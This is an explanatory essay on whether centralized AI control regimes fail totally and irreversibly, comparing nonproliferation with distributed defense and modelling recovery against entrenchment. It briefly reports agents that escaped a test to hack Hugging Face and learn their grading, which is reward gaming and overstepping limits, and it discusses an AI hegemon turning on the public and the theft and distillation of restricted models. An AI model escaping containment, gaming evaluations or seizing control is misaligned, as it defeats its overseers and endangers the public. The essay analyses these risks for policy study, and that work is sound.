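# Whether failure of a centralized AI control regime is total and irreversible

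## Centralized AI control and the argument that it fails completely and for good

Under a centralized AI control regime, one body or a few bodies decide who may build, hold or use dangerous AI capabilities. These include breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, and directing large numbers of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Some forms of central control already exist. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and AI companies keep certain models from the general public. Other forms are still proposals.

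A common objection to centralized AI control is that the regime fails completely and permanently if someone robs, seizes or misuses it, while a society with many independent defenders loses only part of its protection and recovers it. The objection claims both that the central regime would lose all its protection and that it could not get it back, and evidence for one claim may not support the other.

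### Forms of central control

In the most centralized form of AI control, a single project run by one government, a coalition of governments or one company builds the most powerful AI. Everyone else uses it on the project's terms or does without. The project holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The project could still sell supervised access to thousands of firms, which would spread the use of the model but keep the weights in one place.

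Licensing lets several developers stay in business but requires them to get approval. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar system in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. The most capable models would have to pass technical tests and audits, as airliners do, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that failed. Five months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's.

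Limits on advanced chips apply earlier in the supply chain. Developers need many specialized chips to train and run the strongest models, so a government that controls chip sales can slow down those who lack them. These limits are less effective for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. As Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, and export controls then work only at the right chokepoints.

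A company can also act as gatekeeper without any law by releasing a model only to users it chooses. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is strong at finding exploitable flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organizations access so they could look for and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call most of these measures nonproliferation, meaning policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute at Columbia University, April 2025) also ranks the levels at which control can be exercised, from highest to lowest: governments, model developers, application developers, the organizations that deploy applications, and users. Nonproliferation puts control at the highest level possible. Centralization is therefore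 a matter of degree, and a licensing board that oversees six companies is much less centralized than a single project.

### Distributed defense and d/acc

In distributed defense, many independent actors harden their own systems and institutions, with no central gatekeeper. For example, a hospital patches its network, a city tests its wastewater for unfamiliar viruses, and a company that makes synthetic DNA screens its orders. The aim is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, wherever the harm came from. A hospital with working backups can restore its records after an attack, whether the attacker used a stolen American model, a Chinese open-weight model or no AI at all.

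Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, turned this preference into a program called d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that people should speed up the technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and should choose among them the ones that give no extra power to a central authority. The program covers physical, biological, cyber and information defense.

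Buterin illustrates it with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. Pocket air testers receive an update that lets them detect the new virus, filters already clean the air in most buildings, and any modern medical facility can use the free instructions for making a vaccine. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home after a positive test. That is enough to bring the average number of further infections per case below one, so the outbreak dies away without any official having to spot the virus first or order people indoors.

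He also thinks that the defensive and decentralized halves of the program support each other. Where attack is easy, he argues, people either live under constant threat of catastrophe or someone makes himself their protector and stays in power permanently. Making defense easy removes the reason to accept such a protector.

### Theft, capture and abuse

A central regime can go wrong through theft, when people it was meant to exclude gain access to a controlled model, its outputs or its weights. For example, an engineer might copy the weights and sell them to a foreign intelligence service.

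Capture means that people who were not meant to control the regime take control of it. For example, a faction in the security services might force out the licensing board and install its own members. Advanced AI could make such a seizure easier and harder to reverse, which is why some writers worry about AI-enabled coups.

In cases of abuse, the rightful controllers stay in charge but use the regime for purposes it was not set up to serve, as when a licensing board refuses a company a permit because its founder criticized a minister. In a second Knight Institute essay in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as a worrying example of state control over AI research and products. Companies can also be suspected of such abuse. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry and democratic governments to slow the pace of AI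 together, Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was at that moment winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wants AI regulation but objects to letting the leading firms do the regulating.

These failures do different damage. After a theft, the controllers are still in office and have strong reason to repair the breach. After a capture, the people who want to repair the breach no longer have the power to do so. Abuse may leave the original protection in place, since a board that persecutes a critic can still keep terrorists away from the models it guards. An argument that treats "failure" as one event will tend to assume that it is as likely as a theft and as permanent as a capture.

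### The argument in steps

The objection to central control can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Under a centralized regime, protection against dangerous AI depends on one point.
2. When that point fails, all the protection goes.
3. Nobody can undo the loss.
4. Distributed defenders fail only in part, and they recover.

Therefore, society should prefer distributed defense.

Premise 2 describes a total failure, after which the regime protects against none of what its founders built it to stop. Premise 3 describes an irreversible failure, after which people cannot restore the lost protection. A failure can be total but reversible, as when a storm brings down a town's only power line and every house is dark until a crew repairs it the next morning. It can also be irreversible but partial, as when a fire permanently destroys the manuscripts in one of a hundred archives and leaves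 the others untouched.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if central control and distributed defense trade off against each other. If a country can license its AI developers and also patch its hospitals' software, the premises show only that it should not rely on licensing alone. The argument also does not account for how often the central point fails or how much harm it prevents in the meantime, and a regime that works well for twenty years before collapsing may still have been worth having.

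### Single points of failure and brittleness

In the 2025 Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation competes with resilience because it draws attention away from defenses close to where the harm would occur. They add that it leaves only researchers at a few companies with the deep access to leading models that safety research requires. They conclude that, "with limited exceptions", such measures lower resilience and make AI risks worse in the long run.

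The same essay warns that nonproliferation "leads to single points of failure" in two ways. First, restriction reduces the number of models on the market, so more applications run on each one, and an attacker who finds a flaw in a popular model can exploit every application built on it. The essay cites as precedent the worms, self-spreading malicious programs, that struck Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Second, the regime itself could suffer a shock if someone leaks the weights, if the techniques that keep a model's behavior in line with its makers' intentions stop working, or if an adversary learns to train such models. A society that had relied on nonproliferation would have few other defenses in place if any of these happened.

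The Windows worms show that one flaw can expose a great many machines at the same time, but they do not show that the loss is permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the recovery in the 2026 Knight Institute essay. Worms did billions of dollars of damage and fifteen-year-olds knocked major shopping sites and search engines offline, but then rewards for reporting bugs, automated testing, better operating systems and faster patching brought the problem under control. Uniformity also helped with the repair, since one vendor could send the same patch to every machine.

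In that later essay they call nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". They compare it with the control of nuclear weapons, which depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. Even so, enforcing nuclear controls took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the core techniques are common knowledge, rival states can match the leading models within months, and open-weight models are at most a few months behind. They expect any AI nonproliferation regime to erode constantly.

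A regime whose lead over the public shrinks from a year to six months and then to three is failing gradually, which contradicts premise 2. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a sudden failure, in which a breakthrough makes powerful models much cheaper to train, "the dam eventually breaks", and the damage is greater because nobody prepared. This scenario comes closest to supporting premise 3, because no authority can make people forget a technique. But it is a conjecture about a future discovery, and the evidence they present, the short lag between closed and open models, points to gradual erosion.

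"Brittle" is a weaker word than "total" or "permanent". Calling a regime brittle means that a small shock would break it, but leaves open how much of it would survive and whether anyone could repair it. Suppose one regime has a 5 percent chance of breaking in any month, and its staff always have it working again a month later. Over the long run, it is out of action about 5 percent of the time. Suppose another has only a 1 percent chance of breaking each month, but nobody can ever repair it. After ten years, there is about a 70 percent chance that it has broken for good. The first regime is more brittle because it breaks more often, but it is much better to live under.

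Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires only that protection depend heavily on one point, and that the loss be large when that point fails in a society with few other defenses. The loss need not be total or irreversible. Much of their case would hold even if the regime never failed dramatically. If restriction gains only a few months, as they believe, and requires large sacrifices of liberty and money, its benefits do not justify those sacrifices.

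They rely more on premise 4, that distributed defenders recover, but they have become less confident in it. The 2026 Knight Institute essay concedes that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and that Washington's record on resilience is underwhelming. A few months later, there was a series of incidents with AI agents. In the most prominent, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, then judged it plausible that advances in agents would upset the offense-defense balance in cybersecurity, which is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They wrote that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in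 that field, and they called for urgent action to tilt the balance toward defenders. On this account, recovery depends on a society investing in its defenses in advance.

### The loss of countermeasures

Buterin (2025) starts from a different danger, that the central AI itself turns against the people who depend on it. *My response to AI 2027* answers a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed. Buterin objects that the scenario gives one AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly unchanged.

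He suggests that better filtering and ventilation might cut the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warning to infected people threefold, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), which he estimates would stop even measles from spreading. He doubts that people would come through such a war unharmed, but his argument doesn't require that, because a good chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position to lose.

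All this depends on three conditions: local authorities that are not puppets of the dominant AI must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack all of their defenses at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. A single AI with no near rival puts all three in doubt. Buterin's main claim is therefore that building one AI hegemon and trusting it to stay on humanity's side carries a "pretty high risk" of making people less safe, because it removes the countermeasures they would need if the hegemon went wrong. A worldwide surveillance system would make matters worse, since a powerful AI could take it over and use it to attack. Buterin would rather help potential victims defend themselves ("armor the sheep") than hunt down every potential attacker.

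This is a real mechanism for premise 2. If weights leak from a guarded laboratory, the guard is still there and the public is no weaker than before, but if the protector becomes the attacker, the public loses its protection and gains an enemy at the same time. However, Buterin presents the argument as speculative, and it applies to only one form of central control. A licensing board has no army or laboratory, and if it fails, other institutions can still act against whatever it fails to stop.

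He has a separate argument for premise 3, the claim of permanence, based on how AI capability grows. In a 2024 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast he said that putting all power into one organization would create a Big Brother "from which there is no escape". If every AI developer's capability grows exponentially at the same rate, a 10 percent lead stays at 10 percent. If a developer's percentage growth rate rises with its capability, the lead widens. For example, if the speed of growth is proportional to the square of current capability, and the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1, the leader will have reached 110 by the time the follower reaches 10, an elevenfold advantage. Whether AI development follows such a curve is an open question, and the permanence of the hegemon depends heavily on the answer.

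Buterin makes a much weaker claim in *d/acc*, where he writes that "the center is often itself the source of risk". His examples come from Covid: government-funded research that may have caused the pandemic, the World Health Organization's years-long failure to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and a political backlash against coercive rules. Apart from the possible laboratory origin, these errors did partial damage, and the World Health Organization eventually changed its position. They support the weaker claim that central bodies make large mistakes and correct them slowly.

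He does not reject every central mechanism either. If liability law proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical time. In one design, industrial AI chips would run only if they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. No one could authorize a single device without authorizing all of them. The regime would be global and very strong, but someone who gained control of one body could not keep the chips running if the other two objected. Premise 1 is false of such a regime, at least where the danger is AI that keeps running when it should have stopped. The risk is instead that any one of the three bodies could shut down industrial AI by withholding its signature.

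### When few hands may be the only protection

Premise 4 breaks down if one misused system could do unbounded harm. Defenders who stopped all but one attack would have failed only in part, but the remaining attack would be enough to destroy everything. Suppose that each holder of such a system has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe with it each year. With five holders, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is about half a percent. With ten thousand, it is above 99.99 percent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis extends this worry to technology in general. It holds that some technology may devastate civilization by default unless governance becomes far stronger than it is now.

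In their 2025 Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that if one views future AI as a superintelligence, nonproliferation seems appealing and is possibly even necessary, because governments can watch a handful of actors. They reject that view because they find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Still, they acknowledge that some policies they favor, including open model releases and competition among regulators, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

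The practical case for gates does not require unbounded harm. Amodei points to Claude Mythos Preview as proof that a single model can threaten banks, critical infrastructure and national security, and expects that biological risks may soon follow. If harm on that scale can arrive before defenders have adapted, a delay would help them considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricted access may help in the short run. So a few months of central control can support distributed defense, if the defenders use that time to adapt.

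A supporter of central control could accept premises 1 to 3 in full and still favor it. If nothing else will hold back a catastrophe, central control that may one day fail completely and permanently is still better than none. Open release also involves a permanent loss of control, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

This reply assumes that each of a few holders would be no more dangerous than each of many. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI disaster, and expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any rules they write. We can infer little about the risk from the number of holders without knowing who they are and who can restrain them. If holding power without equals raised each of the five holders' yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from one in a thousand to one in ten, the combined risk would be about 41 percent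 a year.

The two camps are closer on the value of AI to defenders. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools against careless or malicious ones, and Buterin thinks defense becomes unrealistic specifically when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. They disagree about how soon defenders should have the strongest systems and whether anyone should be able to deny them access.

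## What "total" and "irreversible" mean

Whether a central failure is total (premise 2 of the objection) and whether it is irreversible (premise 3) are separate questions. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, draws a similar distinction, proposing one precautionary principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones. Sunstein argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how likely or how large it is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. He also argues that when a catastrophe is possible, they should give special attention to the worst case, partly because people underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters even when it is unlikely.

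### Total failure as a share of protection

The protection a regime gives is the difference between the harm people would expect without it and the harm they expect while it works. A failure removes some share of that difference:

share lost = (harm after the failure − harm with the regime working) ÷ (harm without a regime − harm with the regime working)

Suppose a country would expect ten serious AI-assisted attacks a year without its control regime and two with it. If a theft raises the number to four, the regime has lost a quarter of its protection. If the number rises to ten, the failure is total. The loss can also exceed 100 percent. If someone captures the regime and turns its AI on the public, and attacks rise to fourteen a year, people are worse off than if the regime had never existed. An AI hegemon attacking the people who depend on it, as Buterin describes, would be a failure of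 this kind.

Even if the regime fails totally, a society keeps whatever other defenses it has. For example, a hospital's backups still work after the licensing board closes. But if people neglected those defenses because they trusted the regime, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, they may suffer more than ten attacks a year when it fails.

Losing a large share of the protection need not cause much harm, because a board that prevented almost nothing can fail totally with little effect. The share also depends on what counts as the regime. The theft of one model's weights ends all central control over that model, but it may be a loss of only a few percent across all the models, developers and chips the regime controls. Premise 2 says that all the protection is lost, so it has to be judged against the whole regime.

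### Degrees of irreversibility

Every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time does not run backward. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a couple who spend July in Greece and can never spend that July elsewhere. More usefully, an effect is irreversible when restoration is impossible or extremely difficult "on a relevant timescale". He suspects that irreversibility is a continuum and that the practical question is how much a reversal would cost. People can restore many lost forests if they spend enough, though no amount of spending can restore a life.

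*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as its absolute end. A change's position on the scale depends on how long its effects last, how much it costs to revoke, and whether anything can substitute for what people lost. Substitutes are easier to find when people value a thing for what it did than when they want the identical thing back. Central control of AI is valuable mostly for what it does. If one parliament repeals a licensing law and the next gets the same protection from liability rules and chip controls, the protection has returned without the licensing board.

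The relevant timescale for AI may be short. If open-weight models are at most a few months behind the leading ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, then control over any particular model is worth having only for those months. A government that needs two years to regain control has in practice lost it for good. The short lead also limits the damage from a theft. The thieves keep the weights forever but gain little advantage from them once anyone can download an equally capable model.

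Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed the environmental literature in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* and found that the two terms are used to make value judgments as well as to describe changes. Someone who calls a coup irreversible may likewise mean that nobody could undo it or that the risk of one is unacceptable.

Economists have a separate reason for treating irreversible harm differently from harm that is merely large. Sunstein traces it to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who considered whether authorities should open a virgin redwood forest to logging before they know what each choice is worth. Since logging can't be undone, preserving the forest for now lets the authorities keep both choices available. Waiting therefore has value, which economists call option value.

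The same reasoning applies to releasing model weights. Suppose that publishing a model's weights has an 80 percent chance of doing good worth 10 units and a 20 percent chance of doing harm worth 20. Publishing at once is worth 4 units on average (8 − 4). If a year of testing would reveal whether publishing would do good or harm, a company that waits can publish only in the good case, and the average rises to 8. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as the delay loses less than 4 units of value.

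Option value thus gives some support to restricting a model at first, since its holder can publish the weights later but can't recall them once they are published. But Sunstein warns that every option may carry a risk of irreversible loss. Cutting fossil fuel use, for example, may lead countries to rely more on nuclear power, which carries its own risk of irreversible harm. Similarly, a society that sets up a single AI project to prevent leaks may end up with a ruler it cannot remove.

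One way to keep that choice open is to make the arrangement temporary. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought, suggests that governments run the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work, under an explicitly interim agreement. They would commit to renegotiating it after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organization Intelsat once did. The deadline helps only if the other parties can still enforce it when it arrives.

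### Restoring the regime and undoing the harm

Restoring a regime does not undo what happened while it was down. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes losses after which nothing can restore the earlier state, or for which the available remedies are not enough. If an outsider uses a restricted model for two days to plan the release of a virus, and the company closes the account on the third, the regime has recovered completely, but any deaths the virus causes are permanent. Conversely, a faction might gain permanent control of an AI project before anyone has been hurt.

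In premise 3, "nobody can undo the loss" has to refer to the loss of protection. If it referred to deaths, it would be just as true of distributed defense, because repairing a hospital's failed systems does not bring back a patient who died when they failed. Premise 4, that distributed defenders recover, would then be false in the same sense. If an attack kills everyone, nobody is left to restore anything, whether the attacker got past a central gatekeeper or ten thousand independent defenders.

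### Speed and detection lag

A fast failure isn't necessarily permanent, though people easily confuse the two. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, treats speed and irreversibility as separate characteristics of a risk. A risk has "high velocity" if it can materialize rapidly, perhaps faster than people can respond. It is difficult or impossible to reverse if the changes it brings are permanent or take extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy. For example, a blackout happens fast but is usually reversible, whereas no government can reverse the gradual spread of AI know-how.

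Speed determines how much the controllers can save during a failure, but they can save nothing until they know about it. The detection lag is the time between a failure and its discovery by someone able to act on it. In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* dates the start of the access to April 7. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* appeared on April 21, so the public learned of the breach two weeks after it began. Anthropic may have learned of it sooner, in which case the detection lag was shorter.

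The words "able to act" matter most after a capture. A whole country may hear of a coup within an hour, but if the judges and officers who could reverse it are in prison, recovery cannot begin until someone else can attempt it.

### Four test cases

An outsider's brief use of a restricted model is a partial and reversible failure. In the Mythos case, according to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was. A few people gained access to one model, and the restriction still held for almost everyone else. Whoever runs the servers can end this kind of access by cancelling the credentials, though finding those credentials may take time. Fortune reported that the group still had access when the story broke.

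When a licensing law is repealed, the failure is total but reversible. Once the repeal takes effect, the licensing board no longer protects anyone. But the legislature can pass the law again, and if it refuses, voters can elect a new legislature. The recovery may be incomplete, because in the meantime developers could publish model weights that no later law can recall. The board would still regain its power over every model that came afterward.

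If a thief copies the weights of one model and posts them online, the failure is irreversible because nobody can find and delete every copy. But it is only partial if the regime still holds many other models, and the controllers can protect the next model better.

The remaining case is a ruler who controls all advanced AI and whom nobody can remove. The ruler may still keep the models away from terrorists, so some of the original protection could survive, but only for as long as it suited the ruler, who could turn the same AI on the public at any time. The failure is total because nobody else can count on any of the protection, and irreversible because the people who want it back have no way to get it.

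This resembles what the philosopher Toby Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia in *The Precipice* (2020), "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Ord counts it as an existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. His category is narrower than an irreversible failure of AI control because it also requires that the future have little or no value. If a ruler governed tolerably but nobody could ever remove them, the failure would be irreversible but would not be a dystopia in Ord's sense.

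The ruler could resign. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that defining "lock-in" as a state nobody can leave excludes cases where the people in power could change course but never will, which he thinks are among the central cases. So irreversibility has to be relative to someone, because a ruler can be able to easily undo an arrangement that nobody else can.

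The objection to central control depends on this last case, because premises 2 and 3 have to be true of the same failure and none of the other three examples satisfies both. Readers can easily overlook this if they think of a repeal or a collapse when reading premise 2 and of leaked weights when reading premise 3. Each premise then looks plausible, but no single event has made both true. Individually, the other failures also closely resemble those of distributed defense, where defenders lose things permanently in some places and recover in others.

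The breakthrough in cheap training that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would also cause a total and irreversible failure, without involving a ruler. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls such changes "practically irreversible" and gives the example of nuclear weapons, which changed great powers' calculations in a way that is extremely hard to reverse. But this kind of breakthrough is different from theft, capture or abuse. It could happen with or without centralized control, and it would give the same models to people who attack distributed defenders. The irremovable ruler is the only danger that central control itself makes more likely.

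### The race between recovery and entrenchment

A faction that seizes an AI project can still be removed at first. Its opponents will try to regain control while the faction replaces officials, rewrites laws and perhaps trains the AI systems to obey only its own members. The failure becomes permanent if the faction secures its control before its opponents can remove it.

A simple model of this race uses two rates. The recovery rate, r, is the chance per month that people restore the lost control, once someone able to act knows of the failure. The entrenchment rate, k, is the chance per month that whoever gained from the failure makes it permanent. If both rates are constant and nothing else intervenes, the average time to each event is one divided by its rate. A recovery that takes 12 months on average has a rate of 1/12, or about 8 percent a month.

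Suppose first that the right people discover the failure immediately. In any short interval, the chance of entrenchment is k times the length of the interval and the chance of recovery is r times its length. Whenever the race ends, then, the odds are k to r that entrenchment ended it, and these odds never change because the rates are constant. Calculus gives the same answer. The chance that the race is still undecided after t months is e^(−(k+r)t), and the integral of k·e^(−(k+r)t) over all future times is k/(k + r). So

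chance that the failure becomes permanent = k/(k + r)

A detection lag gives the faction a head start. During a lag of d months only entrenchment can happen, and the chance that it has not happened by the end is e^(−kd). After that the ordinary race begins, which the people trying to restore control win with a chance of r/(k + r). They have to get through both stages, so

chance that the failure becomes permanent = 1 − e^(−kd) × r/(k + r)

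The table shows the results for a mean recovery time of 12 months. The inputs are all illustrative, not estimates of a real regime.

| Mean time to entrenchment | Chance of permanence, no lag | Chance of permanence, three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9% | 11% |
| 2 years | 33% | 41% |
| 6 months | 67% | 80% |

If entrenchment takes ten years on average, the failure will probably be temporary, and a three-month delay in detecting it raises the chance that it is permanent by only about two percentage points. If entrenchment takes six months on average, the failure will probably be permanent, and the same delay adds thirteen points. A faction that entrenches this quickly has a 39 percent chance of finishing before anyone able to stop it finds out, so the chance of permanent failure would be 39 percent even if recovery were instant upon discovery. Early detection therefore becomes much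 more valuable if advanced AI speeds up entrenchment.

Without a lag, the chance of permanence depends on the ratio between the rates. If a faction entrenches in six months on average, its opponents would have to recover control in about 18 days on average to bring that chance back down to 9 percent.

The same formula applies to the test cases. After a licensing law is repealed, k is close to zero unless the winners can also stop future legislatures from acting, so the failure almost certainly ends. For copied weights, r is zero because nobody can retrieve them, so the formula gives a 100 percent chance of permanence. After a capture, both rates may be well above zero, so the failure could either end or become permanent.

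At the moment of capture, "irreversible" describes a possible outcome that has some probability. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses a similar choice between defining such a catastrophe ex post, by how things turned out, and ex ante, by the prospects at the time. MacAskill favors a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that is close to the ex ante view. On their definition, a feature of the world is locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run drops significantly. MacAskill points out that "significantly" has no exact threshold, so there is no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects. A capture with a 9 percent chance of permanence and one with an 80 percent chance are both reversible when they happen, but few people would consider them the same kind of failure.

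### Changing rates, repeated failures and interim harm

Real rates are unlikely to stay constant. New rulers may be easy to remove in their first week and much harder after a year, when they have chosen the generals and judges. MacAskill calls one version of this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government might start with enough power to stay in office for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40.

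Whether such a sequence leads to permanent rule depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the leaders have a 10 percent chance of losing power in each of these lengthening terms. They would have a 35 percent chance of still being in office after ten terms, or 10,230 years, but they would eventually lose power. If the risk instead halves with each term, from 10 percent to 5 and then to 2.5, they have about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

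The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any power could last forever. He thinks it would require a sudden jump in AI capability, which he is skeptical of. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* adds that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. That may be a good reply to a claim about eternity, but for premise 3, ten thousand years of rule that nobody can end is irreversible on any timescale that matters to the people living under it.

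The formula also covers only one failure, but a regime that recovers can fail again. If each failure has a 9 percent chance of becoming permanent, the chance that at least one of five does is about 38 percent. Restoring a regime without repairing the weakness that let someone seize it can therefore leave people in considerable danger, even if they have recovered several times.

The formula also doesn't count the harm that people suffer before the race ends. With a mean recovery time of 12 months, a mean entrenchment time of 10 years and no lag, the race lasts almost 11 months on average. If the mean entrenchment time is 6 months instead, the race lasts 4 months on average, and the faction usually wins. A temporary failure can therefore last longer than a race that ends in permanent control, and it can be a catastrophe if the people in control do enough damage each month.

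## Stolen access and copied outputs: what can be cut off

"Theft" of an AI model can mean three things. An outsider may use the model while it stays on its owner's computers, train an imitation on its answers, or copy the weights and run the model elsewhere. Whether anyone can undo the loss depends heavily on which of these happened. Someone who only uses the model needs the owner's computers for every answer. Someone who trains an imitation needs them only while collecting answers, and someone who has the weights doesn't need them at all.

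### Using a model without holding it

AI companies usually keep their models on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. A customer's program identifies itself with an API key, a secret string of characters that works like a password. Someone who steals a key can do nearly everything the customer can, but neither of them has a copy of the model. Every request still passes through the company's servers, so the company can record or refuse it.

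The records are also the owner's main way to notice a theft. Logins from unexpected places, a sudden rise in volume or requests that don't fit the customer's business can all reveal a thief. But a stolen key belongs to a genuine customer, so the thief's first requests may look like ordinary work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers the company linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They stole AI keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain.

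Once the owner discovers the stolen access, it can cancel the key, close the account, cut off a contractor or, at worst, take the model offline for everybody until it finds the security gap. The thief then can't use the model without finding another way in.

Cutting off a thief's access doesn't undo what the thief has already learned. Cancelling a key doesn't return a retailer's data, and someone who used a restricted model to find flaws in software still knows them after the account closes. A flaw is useful, however, only until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. Mozilla used a preview of Claude Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. If a thief had found some of the same flaws, Mozilla's patches would have made that knowledge useless against every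 updated browser, even if nobody knew of the theft. The model's owner can end the access, but the people who make and run the software have to fix the flaws and install the patches.

### The Mythos case

Outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the model and offered it to about 50 organizations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed this two weeks later, relying on documents and a person familiar with the matter. The users belonged to a private Discord channel whose members gather information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

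The group reportedly used the model regularly but only for harmless tasks. It avoided cyberattacks so that it wouldn't be detected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Bloomberg's source claimed the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

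That wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic learned of the access from the journalists. If so, the company's monitoring missed it for 14 days, and Anthropic found out because someone told the journalists.

Two weeks could have been long enough for serious harm. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had complete, working attack programs by morning. The damage seems to have stayed small because the unauthorized users wanted to play with a new model. So although most of the regime survived, this case is weak evidence that the next theft will do little damage.

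Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. The investigation was still under way, and its full scope unclear, when Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* described it. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos from December 2025 to August 2026, and no attempts to distill Mythos Preview. Both findings fit the users' account of themselves, but they also depend on Anthropic's ability to recognize misuse in its own records.

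David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports him. If 2,000 people can use a model and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one does is about 86 percent. Anthropic wanted many defenders to have the model early, but each organization it added made a leak more likely.

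### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the simplest version, they send the teacher many prompts, keep the good answers, and adjust the student's weights so that it is more likely to give those answers to the same prompts. Answers that include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the method as well as the result.

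A teacher model can also score a student model's attempts at tasks. In reinforcement learning, the developers' training program strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score, so the student can improve without copying the teacher's text.

AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation counts as a form of theft here when the people collecting the model's answers are ones the owner meant to exclude. They end up with the answers and a student model trained on them, which is usually weaker than the teacher. The student is also unlikely to have the teacher's safeguards, since its new owners decide what it will refuse to do.

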